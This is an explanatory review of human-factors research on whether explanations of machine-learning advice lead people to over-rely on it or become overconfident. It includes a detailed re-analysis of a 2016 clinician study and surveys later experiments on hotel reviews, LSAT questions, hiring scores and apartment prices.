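# Do explanations of machine-learning decisions make people overconfident and less trusting of their own judgement?

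## What counts as an explanation, and how trust, reliance and confidence are measured

A machine-learning system finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. In many workplaces, its output serves as advice. Software marks a photographed mole as probably malignant, or a hotel review as probably fake, and a person decides what to do. The screen may also show a reason. Researchers who build such displays call their field explainable AI, but programs were explaining their output before the field had that name. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, already had a substantial explanation component.

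Designers add explanations to a system's advice in the hope that users will follow the advice when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. In 2016 the human-computer interaction researcher Simone Stumpf and colleagues warned that explanations can instead leave users overconfident, or ready to defer to the system against their own judgement. Researchers testing that warning need to define their terms carefully, because "trust" in this literature can mean a feeling, an action or a rating on a slider.

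### Kinds of explanation

Explanation here means anything a system shows a user as the reason for its output, whether or not it reflects how the system produced that output. Large neural networks are too complicated to read directly, so developers commonly run a second algorithm afterwards to estimate what drove the result, and this estimate can be wrong. Martens and colleagues give the example of a credit decision explained by the applicant's stable employment when the model never used employment, and they call such an explanation unfaithful. The definition also covers placebic explanations, which are worded as reasons but carry no information.

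The simplest kind of explanation lists the facts or features that weighed most in the result. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) coloured the words of hotel reviews according to how strongly each had pushed the system towards "fake" or "genuine". For images, the equivalent is a heatmap laid over the picture. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) made heatmaps by blacking out one small square of a visual puzzle at a time and measuring how much the system's score for its chosen answer changed. The squares that changed it most appear in hot colours. Explanations by example show the user similar earlier cases, usually with their labels.

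An explanation can also be prose written by a language model. Cohen and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, to explain the logic behind each answer in three or four lines. They showed participants the unedited text, including when the answer was wrong.

A stated certainty, such as "87% sure", is less clearly a kind of explanation, because it indicates how much weight an answer deserves but not why. Some experiments treat it as another form of support, alongside heatmaps and prose. In the fact-checking experiment *Show me the evidence* (2026), however, even the group without explanations saw a certainty next to each verdict (31% in the sample item). The "no explanation" groups in two studies may therefore have received different amounts of information.

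### Four outcomes

Trust is a belief that the system is dependable. Researchers measure it by questionnaire, often after the task. Schemmer and colleagues, for example, asked people to rate their agreement with statements such as "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy" on a seven-point scale. Reliance is the behaviour of following the system's advice. Decision confidence is how sure the person is that their final answer, given after seeing the advice, is right. Self-confidence is how sure they are of their own ability, or of the answer they reached unaided.

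Trust and reliance can easily differ. Someone can distrust a bank adviser and still think the advice is the best on offer, as Schemmer and colleagues illustrate. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) argue that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. The measured correlations support this. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people with higher scores on a trust scale followed the advice more often, but the scores accounted for only 18% of the variation. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) studied 223 dermatologists judging photographs of skin lesions. Trust scores accounted for about 6% of the variation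 in how far the doctors moved towards the system's view. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained of invented facts and weak mathematics in AI tools but relied on them anyway. A questionnaire showing that explanations raise trust is therefore weak evidence about whether people will follow more bad advice.

The two kinds of confidence, in a decision and in one's own judgement, are easier to mix up. Suppose a dermatologist is 60% sure that a mole is benign. The system marks it malignant and highlights an irregular border. She switches, and is now 90% sure that it is malignant. Her decision confidence has risen by 30 points, while her confidence in her own judgement may well have dropped. Someone can therefore become overconfident and less trusting of their own judgement at the same time, because the extra certainty comes from the system.

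Self-confidence also affects reliance. In a puzzle study by Cohen and colleagues, when the system contradicted their first answers, participants gave up those they were least sure of (1 on a five-point scale) 82% of the time and those they were surest of 36% of the time.

What participants did, or the question they answered, is a safer guide to what a study measured than the name of the variable. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) uses "overtrust" for switching to a wrong suggestion, which is a form of reliance. Schemmer and colleagues use "self-confidence" for ratings that people gave both before and after the advice, but the later rating is decision confidence.

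Liking an explanation is also different from all four. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), a test of software that advises on shift plans, users liked the explanations, and eye-tracking showed that they spent more time looking at that part of the screen. But they accepted about as many suggestions as before, and neither their trust scores nor their confidence in their decisions changed significantly.

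### Rates, gaps and an invented case

Over-reliance means following advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. As rates:

$$\text{over-reliance rate} = \frac{\text{wrong suggestions accepted}}{\text{all wrong suggestions}}$$

$$\text{under-reliance rate} = \frac{\text{right suggestions rejected}}{\text{all right suggestions}}$$

The denominators differ, so a person who accepts everything scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

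Overconfidence is a subtraction:

$$\text{overconfidence} = \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}$$

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tried out 30 two-choice reasoning questions on 90 students, with no AI involved. The students averaged 64.3% confidence and 47% accuracy, so they were overconfident by 17.3 percentage points. The researchers wanted questions that people tend to get wrong, which widens this gap. The subtraction only works when both numbers are percentages; a confidence rating of 4 out of 5 can't be treated as 80%. Because the score compares averages, someone who is 70% sure of every answer and right on 70% of them scores zero, even if they can't tell which answers are wrong.

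A hypothetical example shows how far these measures can diverge. A system advises a person on 100 yes-or-no questions and is right on 80. Without explanations, the person accepts 8 of the 20 wrong suggestions and rejects 20 of the 80 right ones. With explanations, the person accepts 12 of the wrong suggestions and rejects 8 of the right ones. Because the questions are yes-or-no, rejecting a wrong suggestion means answering correctly.

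| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted (of 20) | 8 | 12 |
| Right suggestions rejected (of 80) | 20 | 8 |
| Over-reliance rate | 40% | 60% |
| Under-reliance rate | 25% | 10% |
| Correct final answers (of 100) | 60 + 12 = 72 | 72 + 8 = 80 |
| Mean confidence | 75% | 90% |
| Overconfidence | 3 points | 10 points |

Over-reliance has risen by half, but accuracy has also risen, because right suggestions outnumber wrong ones four to one. The person accepts 12 more right suggestions and only 4 more wrong ones. These explanations would therefore look like a success in a study that reported only accuracy and a hazard in one that reported only over-reliance. Confidence has risen by 15 points, while accuracy has risen by 8.

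Has the person become any better at telling good advice from bad? Schoeffer and colleagues supply a way to check. If someone accepts a share $A$ of the suggestions blindly, and a share $p$ of the suggestions is right, their expected accuracy is

$$A\,p + (1-A)(1-p).$$

The person in the example accepted 68 suggestions without explanations and 84 with them. With $p = 0.8$, accepting suggestions at random at those rates would give 60.8% and 70.4% correct. The person actually scored 72% and 80%, which is 11.2 and 9.6 points higher. So accepting more suggestions accounts for a little more than the whole 8-point improvement, and the person's discernment declined slightly. Accepting all 100 suggestions would also have given 80%.

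In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with a system that was right 75% of the time. Explanations improved accuracy by making people follow the system's advice more, whether it was right or wrong.

The term "over-reliance" can be misleading because Schoeffer and colleagues define it by quantity. A person over-relies when they accept a larger share of the advice than the share that is correct. By that definition, the person in the example under-relies at 68% and over-relies at 84%, regardless of which suggestions they accepted.

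### Asking for an answer first

The over-reliance rate counts a person as having accepted wrong advice even if they would have made the same mistake alone. To see whether the advice changed anything, researchers ask participants to answer alone first, then show them the advice and let them revise their answer. Of 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 used some version of this staged design.

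Studies that record people's answers before showing them the AI's advice can also use two measures from Schemmer and colleagues. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of initially wrong answers that people corrected, counting only cases where the advice was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of initially right answers that people kept, counting only cases where the advice was wrong.

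$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers corrected after right advice}}{\text{wrong first answers that met right advice}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept after wrong advice}}{\text{right first answers that met wrong advice}}$$

Both exclude cases where the person and the system were right together or wrong together, because the advice may not have caused their agreement.

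The dermatologists' data show what the difference amounts to. Each doctor judged 24 images, and the system gave wrong advice on 5 of them. Right advice met a wrong first answer 1,384 times, and the doctors corrected themselves in 139 of those cases, a RAIR of 10.0%. Wrong advice met a right first answer 569 times, and they stood firm in 487, an RSR of 85.6%. These are stubborn people. Yet the plain over-reliance rate, worked out from the same counts, looks alarming: the final answer was wrong in 625 of the 1,115 cases with wrong advice, or 56%. In 543 of the 625 the doctor had been wrong before seeing any advice. Only 82 times did a doctor abandon a right answer. (Küper and colleagues scored the middle of the answer slider as wrong, so some of the 543 may be indecision.)

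A study needs to report both ratios, because a display can raise one while lowering the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw similar examples followed the system more, whether it was right or wrong. Their RAIR was higher than that of people who saw only features, and their RSR was lower than that of people who saw no explanation.

People who answer before seeing the advice may anchor on that answer, and Schoeffer and colleagues add that many real decisions have no such step, because the advice is on the screen from the start. Experiments that ask for a first answer may therefore make people look more independent than they would be at work.

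### Isolating the explanation

Some researchers add a third stage and hold the explanation back until the end. Cohen and colleagues used this design with 27 students and a set of visual puzzles. The students gave their own answer, saw the system's answer, then saw its explanation. At each stage they could revise their answer, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Accuracy was 37.0% at first, 49.8% after they saw the system's answer and 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Average confidence at the same stages was 3.66, 3.61 and 3.81.

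That last rise in confidence may have come from the explanation or from the extra time the students had, since they were looking at the puzzle for a third time. No group took a third look without an explanation, so the study can't separate the two effects.

Comparing people who get explained advice with people who get no help is worse, because it attributes the effect of the advice to the explanation. In a second experiment by Cohen and colleagues, unaided participants solved 24.6% of the puzzles, while the four groups with some form of AI support solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. If the study had included only an unaided group and an explanation group, explanations would have appeared to more than double accuracy. But one of the four supported groups saw only the prediction, without an explanation, and it did not differ significantly from the other three.

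Isolating the effect of an explanation requires comparing advice alone with the same advice plus an explanation, with the same task and the same number of chances to answer. Even Cohen and colleagues' second experiment falls slightly short of this, because two different systems supplied the predictions and the prediction-only group saw a mixture of both.

The hotel-review experiment comes closer. All participants first judged each review alone. Then 100 of them saw the system's verdict, 99 saw the verdict with the coloured words, and everyone could revise their answer. RAIR was 29.6% with the verdict alone and 38.9% with the colouring, a borderline significant difference. RSR was 71.9% and 69.5% respectively, a difference well within chance. Schemmer and colleagues had picked reviews on which the system was wrong half the time. At $p = 0.5$, the formula for blind acceptance gives 50% whatever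 the value of $A$, so blindly accepting more verdicts could not have raised anyone's score. The group with coloured words still gained 2.5 points between first and final answers, while the other group lost 1.6. Average trust was 4.40 out of 7 with the colouring and 4.45 without it.

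## The 2015 and 2016 studies behind the claim

The 2016 warning comes from *Explanations Considered Harmful? User Interactions with Machine Learning Systems*, which Simone Stumpf wrote with her City University London colleagues Adrian Bussone and Dympna O'Sullivan. Its title adds a question mark to "considered harmful", a phrase famous in computing since Edsger Dijkstra's 1968 letter against the "go to" statement.

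They wrote the paper for a one-day workshop on human-centred machine learning at CHI 2016, a large yearly conference on human-computer interaction. Gillies (2016), in *3rd CALL FOR PAPERS*, set a deadline of 8 January for submissions and 15 January for decisions, which left reviewers a week. *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020), a study of people who label training data, lists the paper under the proceedings of the main conference. Readers who see it listed that way will probably think it was reviewed more heavily than it was. The title is also ambiguous now, because Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) reused it in *Explanations considered harmful*, a separate paper on misleading explanations.

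*Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021), a survey of ways to let people correct text-processing software after seeing explanations of its output, cites the 2016 paper for the fairly narrow point that more detailed explanations can cause over-reliance. Over-reliance is a behaviour, and it doesn't establish that users are overconfident or that they feel in control when they are not. The worry about control fits the same group's work on smart heating better.

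Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan made the point about detail before 2016, in *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance in Clinical Decision Support* (2015). The evidence for it is in their experiment, in which they watched a handful of clinicians use a diagnostic tool.

Stumpf's earlier research had given more support to full explanations. *Making Human-Centred Machine Intelligence Intelligible*, a set of Stumpf's slides, reproduces a page from a study of a music recommender. Participants received one of four sets of explanation sheets, which differed in how accurately and completely they described how the program chose songs. The researchers scored each person's understanding by subtracting the number of wrong statements from the number of right ones. Three of the four highest scores went to people with the fullest and most accurate sheets, while most of those with a middling version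 scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the fullest sheets to overload people and the middling version to work best.

So fuller explanations seemed to help people understand a system. But understanding how a program picks songs is different from knowing which of its picks are bad. Bussone and colleagues noted that explanations had improved people's decisions in some earlier studies and made them worse in others.

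### The mocked-up diagnostic tool

The clinicians diagnosed invented patients who had vertigo, tinnitus or recent falls. The study was part of EMBalance, a European project to build software to help family doctors with balance disorders. These disorders are common and hard to identify. In the UK, patients usually need more than four consultations before they get a diagnosis.

Bussone and colleagues almost certainly had seven participants. They list seven primary care practitioners and one nurse practitioner, which makes eight, but they also count five men and two women, and their results table has seven rows. The total of 52 completed cases fits six people doing eight cases each and one who had time for only four. Participants had 6.5 years' experience on average, and none had specialist knowledge of balance disorders. The researchers wanted such people because they would be the users of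 this kind of tool.

Each session lasted about an hour and a half. The researchers printed each fact about a patient on a separate piece of paper and handed the papers over gradually to imitate a consultation. The clinician typed the facts into the program, received one suggested diagnosis, and accepted or rejected it while thinking aloud. The researchers had warned beforehand that suggestions might not always be correct. They said only that the program had a database, and did not otherwise explain how it worked.

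The researchers had made up the program's diagnoses and explanations in advance, a technique known as "Wizard of Oz" testing, which let them decide when the program would be wrong. Four of the eight diagnoses were wrong. Each wrong diagnosis shared some symptoms or test results with the right one, so that clinicians couldn't dismiss it at a glance.

The screen showed two things in support of each diagnosis, one of which was a stated certainty. The researchers treated this as a kind of explanation. The certainty was low for four patients (19% to 28%) and high for the other four (77% to 84%). At each level two diagnoses were right and two were wrong, so the percentages did not indicate which diagnoses were right. For example, a retired woman of 64 with fluctuating hearing loss and tinnitus in both ears got a correct diagnosis of Ménière's disease at 19%. A student of 22 who drank heavily and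 had been falling and vomiting got an incorrect diagnosis of vestibular schwannoma, a benign tumour on the nerve from the inner ear, at 81%.

The other support was a list of facts said to lie behind the diagnosis. Four clinicians saw a full list, with the patient's history, symptoms and examination results, and three saw only the examination results. The researchers matched the two groups by how much the clinicians said they knew about balance disorders. Both lists repeated facts that the clinician had typed in a few minutes earlier. One clinician complained, "It just tells me what I know already."

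### The counts

Clinicians who saw the full list accepted 11 of 15 wrong diagnoses (73%), while those who saw the partial list accepted 7 of 12 (58%). The full-list group rejected 1 of 13 right diagnoses (8%), and the partial-list group rejected 3 of 12 (25%). In the table, codes for clinicians in the full-list group begin with C, and codes for those in the partial-list group begin with S.

| Clinician | Wrong diagnoses accepted | Right diagnoses rejected | Right decisions |
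|---|---|---|---|
| C01 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| C02 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 5 of 8 |
| C03 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 4 |
| C04 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 8 |
| **Full list** | **11 of 15** | **1 of 13** | **16 of 28** |
| S01 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 8 |
| S02 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| S03 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 8 |
| **Partial list** | **7 of 12** | **3 of 12** | **14 of 24** |

The two kinds of error nearly cancelled out, and clinicians decided correctly 57% of the time with the full list and 58% with the partial one. (The paper says both groups were wrong in over half of the cases, but its own counts give 12 errors in 28 cases and 10 in 24.) Neither group was much better than chance at telling good advice from bad. If the clinicians had accepted suggestions at the same rates but at random, they would have been right 48% of the time with the full list and 50% with the partial one,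 which is nine and eight points lower than their actual results.

The tie in accuracy depends on how often the advice was wrong. If the tool had been right 80% of the time, and clinicians had accepted right and wrong diagnoses at the same rates as before, they would have made 79% of their decisions correctly with the full list and 68% with the partial one. But people might well treat a more reliable tool differently, and these percentages don't account for the possibility that accepting a wrong diagnosis harms a patient more than rejecting a right one.

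C04 and S01 accepted everything they saw, one with the full list and one with the partial. C01 and S02 each accepted one wrong diagnosis and rejected one right one. These four clinicians' results cancel out exactly, so the whole difference between the two versions of the tool comes from C02 and C03 in one group and S03 in the other. With so few people behind the difference, it is unclear how much of it is due to the lists.

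Dropping one person at a time leads to the same conclusion. Clinician C03 had time for only four cases, three of which happened to carry wrong diagnoses. Without C03, the full-list group accepted 8 of 12 wrong diagnoses and the partial-list group accepted 7 of 12, a difference of one decision. Without S02, the partial-list group accepted 6 of 8, and the gap disappears. Without S01, the gap more than doubles, to 36 percentage points.

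Bussone and colleagues ran no statistical tests because they had so few participants, but a simple check is possible by hand. Seven people can be split into a group of four and a group of three in 35 ways. If each clinician would have behaved the same way whichever list they saw, 13 of those splits would still give a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction (averaging each clinician's acceptance rate for wrong diagnoses). Luck alone would therefore produce such a gap more than a third of the time, so the result is very weak evidence of a general effect.

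Clinicians accepted 21 of 26 diagnoses shown with high certainty and 18 of 26 shown with low certainty, a gap of 12 percentage points. The abstract calls this a slight effect, and the paper concludes that the percentages "did not seem to sway" people. The gap between the full and partial lists was about 15 points, whether one counts all diagnoses or only the wrong ones, and from this the paper concludes that full lists "promoted over-reliance". The two gaps are too close in size, and both too small, to support such different conclusions. If anything, the comparison of certainties is better controlled, because every clinician saw both high and low percentages. The argument that the lists mattered more has to rest on what the clinicians said.

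### "The system knows more than me"

Before accepting a wrong diagnosis, C02 said, "I guess this thing knows more than me." C02 accepted seven of the eight diagnoses. C04 accepted all eight and said of one, "I would never have thought it would be this," adding that the software had made C04 rethink.

Both clinicians set aside their own view, much as the 2016 warning describes, but neither mentioned the list of facts. C02 deferred to the system's supposed knowledge and C04 to its diagnosis, and both might have said the same if they had seen the diagnosis without the list. A second opinion is also meant to make clinicians reconsider, so C04's remark would look like good practice if the diagnosis had been right.

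The clinicians' answers about trust come closer to the explanations themselves. Participants rated their trust in the tool from 1 to 7 before using it and again at the end. Three of the four who saw the full list ended with a higher rating, against one of the three who saw the partial list. From the interviews and the thinking aloud, the researchers drew three reasons why the full list had been persuasive:

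- It made clinicians believe that the tool drew on detailed, current medical knowledge. C04 took the list as proof that the tool was checking the patient's facts against such knowledge, and spoke of "an algorithm that knows the latest research".
- It suggested that the tool could pick out the facts that matter most for a diagnosis. C02 said that the listed facts were, for the most part, the salient ones.
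- The tool seemed to reason as doctors do. C03 thought it followed "the same system of decision-making that we use".

All of these beliefs were false, because there was no algorithm and nobody had weighed one fact against another. C02, C03 and C04 had seen their own typed notes arranged under a diagnosis and inferred that a competent machine was behind it. Probably the most interesting result in the paper is that a list of facts can give doctors a mistaken idea of how a tool works. This result doesn't depend on the counts, but it also doesn't show how often this happens or whether the mistaken idea made the doctors accept wrong diagnoses. The remarks quoted for the three reasons all come from the clinicians who accepted almost everything. C01, who saw the same full list but rejected half of the diagnoses, supplied none of them. People may also decide to go along with a tool first and find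 reasons to trust it afterwards.

The clinicians didn't rate their confidence in their decisions or in their own ability, so the study can't show whether the full list made them overconfident or less trusting of their own judgement. The paper does cite earlier research in which people with little confidence in their own judgement over-relied more. C02's comment that "the system knows more than me" could describe a doubt that the explanation caused or one that C02 already had. It could also be a reasonable guess about a medical database, coming from a clinician with no specialist training in balance disorders.

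The figures for over-reliance have a related gap, because the researchers didn't record a first diagnosis from the clinicians before the tool gave its answer. The clinicians may have formed ideas as the facts arrived, and some of the 11 wrong diagnoses they accepted with the full list may have replaced ideas that were no better, as happened with most of the dermatologists' errors after wrong advice.

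### Thin explanations and self-reliance

By contrast, clinicians who saw the partial list, which showed only examination results, assumed that the tool had ignored the patient's history and symptoms. S02 concluded that "it's not thinking along the same lines that I am". S03 said they had less confidence in the tool because they saw only examination results, whereas family doctors work mainly from what patients tell them.

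Bussone and colleagues argue that clinicians who distrust a tool for such reasons fall back on their own knowledge, even when that knowledge is poor. They call this self-reliance, which corresponds to under-reliance as defined earlier. Clinicians with the partial list rejected 8 of 24 diagnoses, and those with the full list rejected 5 of 28. But the tool was wrong in five of the eight cases that the partial-list group rejected. S02, who strongly doubted the tool's reasoning, rejected three of the four wrong diagnoses and tied with C01 for the best score in the study. The evidence that thin explanations do harm amounts to three correct diagnoses rejected by the partial-list group, two of them by S03, against one by the full-list group.

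It is also unclear whether the amount of explanation was what mattered. The researchers shortened the list by removing the history and the symptoms, which S02 and S03 said they would have looked at first. Doctors might have much preferred a list of the same length that kept the history and dropped the examinations. The result may therefore reflect which facts doctors want to see more than how many.

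Based on the problems with partial lists, the authors argue that leaving explanations out altogether "is not a viable option", because users would then rely on themselves even more. They write that their results showed a danger in providing no explanations. But every clinician in the study saw a percentage and at least some facts, so the authors are extrapolating from the two conditions they tested to a third, with no explanation, that they did not test.

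The missing comparison weakens the warning about harm just as much. Clinicians who saw only a diagnosis might have accepted fewer than 11 of the 15 wrong diagnoses, the same number, or more. If they had accepted more, even the full list would have been better than no explanation. The experiment can at most support a claim about fuller explanations compared with thinner ones, not about whether explanations as such make people defer.

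The authors acknowledge most of this in their discussion. They call the study exploratory and its results preliminary, and they ask for larger studies in clinical settings. Their conclusion is less cautious, introducing the effects of full and partial lists with "We have shown that". Someone who read only the abstract and the conclusion would think the finding was firmer than seven clinicians and 52 decisions can support.

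### What the clinicians asked for

The researchers also asked the clinicians what would have helped. The small sample matters less here, because the aim was to collect ideas for better designs. Comments from four of the seven clinicians showed that they didn't understand the percentages. S03 wondered whether the 19% for Ménière's disease meant a 19% chance that the diagnosis was correct. Others wanted to know where the figure came from, or how the tool rated the alternatives. C04 was puzzled that plausible diagnoses came with low certainty and surprising ones with high certainty, which was a fair observation, since the researchers had assigned the percentages at random.

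Four clinicians wanted a short description of the suggested disorder, with its risk factors or a typical case, so they could compare it with the patient. Some wanted the tool to explain how a finding led to the diagnosis, for example what a positive head-movement test implies about the inner ear, and three wanted to know how much each finding counted. S02 wanted evidence against the diagnosis as well as for it: "it's the negatives that you look out for as well". The full list contained none, since it presented every fact as support. For a quarter of the suggestions, clinicians asked for a differential diagnosis, meaning the other possible conditions that a doctor tries to rule out.

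Most of these requests, if met, would give doctors a way to test a diagnosis, which a list of their own inputs does not provide. Bussone and colleagues recommended building the requested additions into future tools but didn't test them, and warned that richer explanations might themselves lead to over-reliance. One of the requests supports that concern. C01, who had rejected three of the four wrong diagnoses, said that if the tool explained the significance of positive examination findings, "then I would be more willing to accept it".

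## The view that explanations persuade people to accept wrong answers

Researchers who think explanations mainly persuade would have predicted C01's answer. In their view, an explanation acts as an argument for the system's advice. Because a system can usually produce an argument for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, they expect people who see explanations to accept more of both.

Their scores can still improve if most of the advice is right, as in the invented example of 100 questions. A test of this view should therefore compare how people respond to wrong advice that comes with a reason and how others respond to the same advice without one.

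### From a reason to a belief

The psychology behind this view is older than explainable AI. Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed experiments in which people became more confident that a possibility was true after they had to explain or imagine it. Hirt and Markman describe the same effect for future events. People who explain how a hypothetical outcome might come about rate it as more likely than do people who did not have to explain it.

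According to Koehler, this happens because a person who explains something has to assume for the moment that it is true and see how well it fits the evidence. Making that assumption changes how they frame the problem, how they weigh the evidence and what further information they look for, so viable alternatives come to seem less plausible.

The dermatologist in the earlier example thought a mole was benign until the system marked it malignant and highlighted the border. She had been asking whether the mole was malignant or benign, but now she asks whether it fits a diagnosis of malignant. She counts a slightly uneven border as irregular, though she might otherwise have passed over it. She looks harder at the border and less at whatever had made the mole seem harmless, and she stops looking once she has found what the system pointed to.

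The highlighted border may also make the system look competent, as the list of facts did for some of the clinicians in Bussone and colleagues' study. Users who think a competent system has already assessed the evidence have less reason to assess it themselves.

Koehler's account is hard to apply to software for two reasons. First, his review concerned people who produced explanations themselves, and reading someone else's explanation takes less work and may have less effect. Tešić and Hahn write that providing an explanation consistently increases confidence in the thing explained, but one of the works they cite for this is Koehler's review. Second, Koehler argues that any task that makes people treat a claim as true is enough to raise their confidence in it. A verdict of "malignant" might do that without any highlighting to explain it. The theory therefore predicts that people will lean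 towards advice, but not how much further they will lean when the advice comes with an explanation.

### Wrong advice with a reason attached

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, set out to measure what explanations add. They had noticed that in earlier studies favouring explanations, the system was usually much better at the task than the people were, so anything that made people follow it more would have raised their scores. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the system's help 75%, and the system alone 87%, so leaving the decisions to the system would have given the most accurate results.

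So Bansal and colleagues chose questions that the system and people answered about equally well. Participants labelled 50 reviews of either beer or books as positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The system was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Unaided people in pilot studies scored 87% on beer, 85% on books and 67% on logic. The researchers recruited 1,626 crowd workers, and about 100 in each condition passed the screening and finished.

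Everyone who had the system's help saw its answer and a stated certainty. Some also saw an explanation, which was coloured words or phrases for the reviews and a short argument for the logic questions. One of the researchers wrote these arguments, condensing the explanations of the right answers from a test-preparation book and then defending every wrong option in the same tone and at about the same length. This design suits the persuasion view very well, because the system's wrong answers were as well defended as its right ones.

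People did better with the system's help than either they or the system did alone, but explanations did not improve their results further. On the beer reviews, people scored 89% when shown the system's stated certainty and 88% when the words behind its answer were also highlighted. On the beer and logic tasks, people with explanations did better when the system was right and worse when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

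The system was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews and wrong on 8, so for the results to tie, people's accuracy had to fall by about five points on its mistakes for every point it rose on its right answers. This is probably partly a ceiling effect, because people must already have been accepting most of the right advice, which left more room for them to get worse than to get better.

On the book reviews, the highlighting had the opposite effect. When the system was wrong, people who saw the highlighting did about five points better than people who saw only the system's certainty. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the system's mistakes on books were mostly ones that people found easy. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, and some began ignoring the system after seeing it make such mistakes. In a sample of participants' own descriptions, 30% of those judging book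 reviews said they had mostly ignored the system, compared with 11% of those doing logic questions.

Those descriptions also give some idea of how people used the explanations. The researchers coded 409 of them and found that 29 people had used the highlighted words to skim the review faster, while only 17 had used the explanation to check the system's reasoning. In a pilot study, people followed wrong advice less often when the system highlighted the evidence for both answers instead of only for its own answer. This is the result to expect from Koehler's account, because the second set of highlights draws the reader's attention back to the alternative.

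*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, a hiring experiment published in 2026 by Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, found that explanations did harm without the benefit that Bansal's participants got when the system was right. The 218 participants rated six applicants' suitability for a job as an insurance and finance clerk, from 0 to 100%. They saw each applicant's CV and a score from the system. Three scores were accurate, judged against the ratings of six graduate students in organisational psychology, and three were 40% too low.

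Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five factors, such as work experience, final grade and English, had counted for or against the applicant. For the wrong scores, the researchers lowered the bars as well. One applicant had an above-average final grade, fluent English and expert office skills, but the chart showed the grade and the English as weaknesses and the office skills as only a slight strength. Hunsicker and colleagues expected the contradiction with the CV, which was on the same page, to alert people to the mistake.

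People who saw the chart followed wrong scores more closely than people who saw only the score, but the chart made no difference when the scores were accurate. The effect was small (a correlation of −0.17, or about 3% of the variation), and the researchers found it in an exploratory analysis after their main prediction had failed. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001 for the key interaction, but its test statistic gives about 0.007, which is still significant. The finding needs to be replicated.

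In the questionnaires, people with the chart felt they understood the system better, at 3.04 on a five-point scale against 2.58. They didn't rate it as more competent or say they trusted it more, and the wrong scores surprised them about as much as everyone else, but they corrected those scores less. This counts against the idea that an explanation works by making the system look competent, at least in this study. The idea that it works by making people feel they understand the system fits the data better, though the researchers didn't test whether that feeling was the cause.

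### Faults in plain view

An explanation might also make people miss a mistake without persuading them that the answer is right, because their attention is limited. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple formula. Some participants saw the formula, which added $1,000 for each square foot and $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only the price it produced. The prices were the same for everyone, so any difference in behaviour had to come from seeing the formula.

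The formula is obviously flawed because it ignores how many bathrooms make sense for the number of bedrooms. So the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the formula adds $700,000 for two bathrooms that hardly anyone would want. People who could see the formula add this amount corrected the price less than people who couldn't.

The difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation in the first experiment and about a third in the second and fourth, based on a rough conversion of the reported test statistics. The second experiment repeated the first with prices cut to a tenth. These effects are modest, but the researchers found them three times with different people.

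However, these results are weaker evidence for persuasion than they first appear. On ordinary apartments, people who saw a short formula followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of a long one. If seeing the formula had persuaded people, they should have followed it more closely on those apartments too. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues blame information overload, arguing that people busy with the coefficients didn't notice the unusual number of bathrooms.

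The results of two changes to the procedure support them. In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they heard anything about a model, and those who then saw the formula did no worse on the odd apartment than those who didn't. In the fourth, the formula again made no significant difference among participants who saw a red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

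The researchers also considered an anchoring effect. In the first two experiments, participants had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own price. Those who could see the formula guessed its inflated figure fairly well, and their guess stayed on the screen while they estimated the price themselves. But the problem persisted in the fourth experiment, which left out this step, so anchoring on the guess can't be the whole explanation.

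Much of the harm also came from the advice itself. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without a model made smaller errors than people with one, whether or not they could see how it worked.

These experiments tested laypeople on a casual task. *Interpreting Interpretability*, a 2020 study by Kaur, Nori and colleagues, looked at data scientists, whose job includes finding faults in models. The researchers gave 11 of them a data set on income, a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000, and one of two popular tools that chart how much each feature contributes to a model's predictions. They had built in six problems of the kind data scientists deal with at work. For instance, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data, so the chart of age against income had a strange spike at 38.

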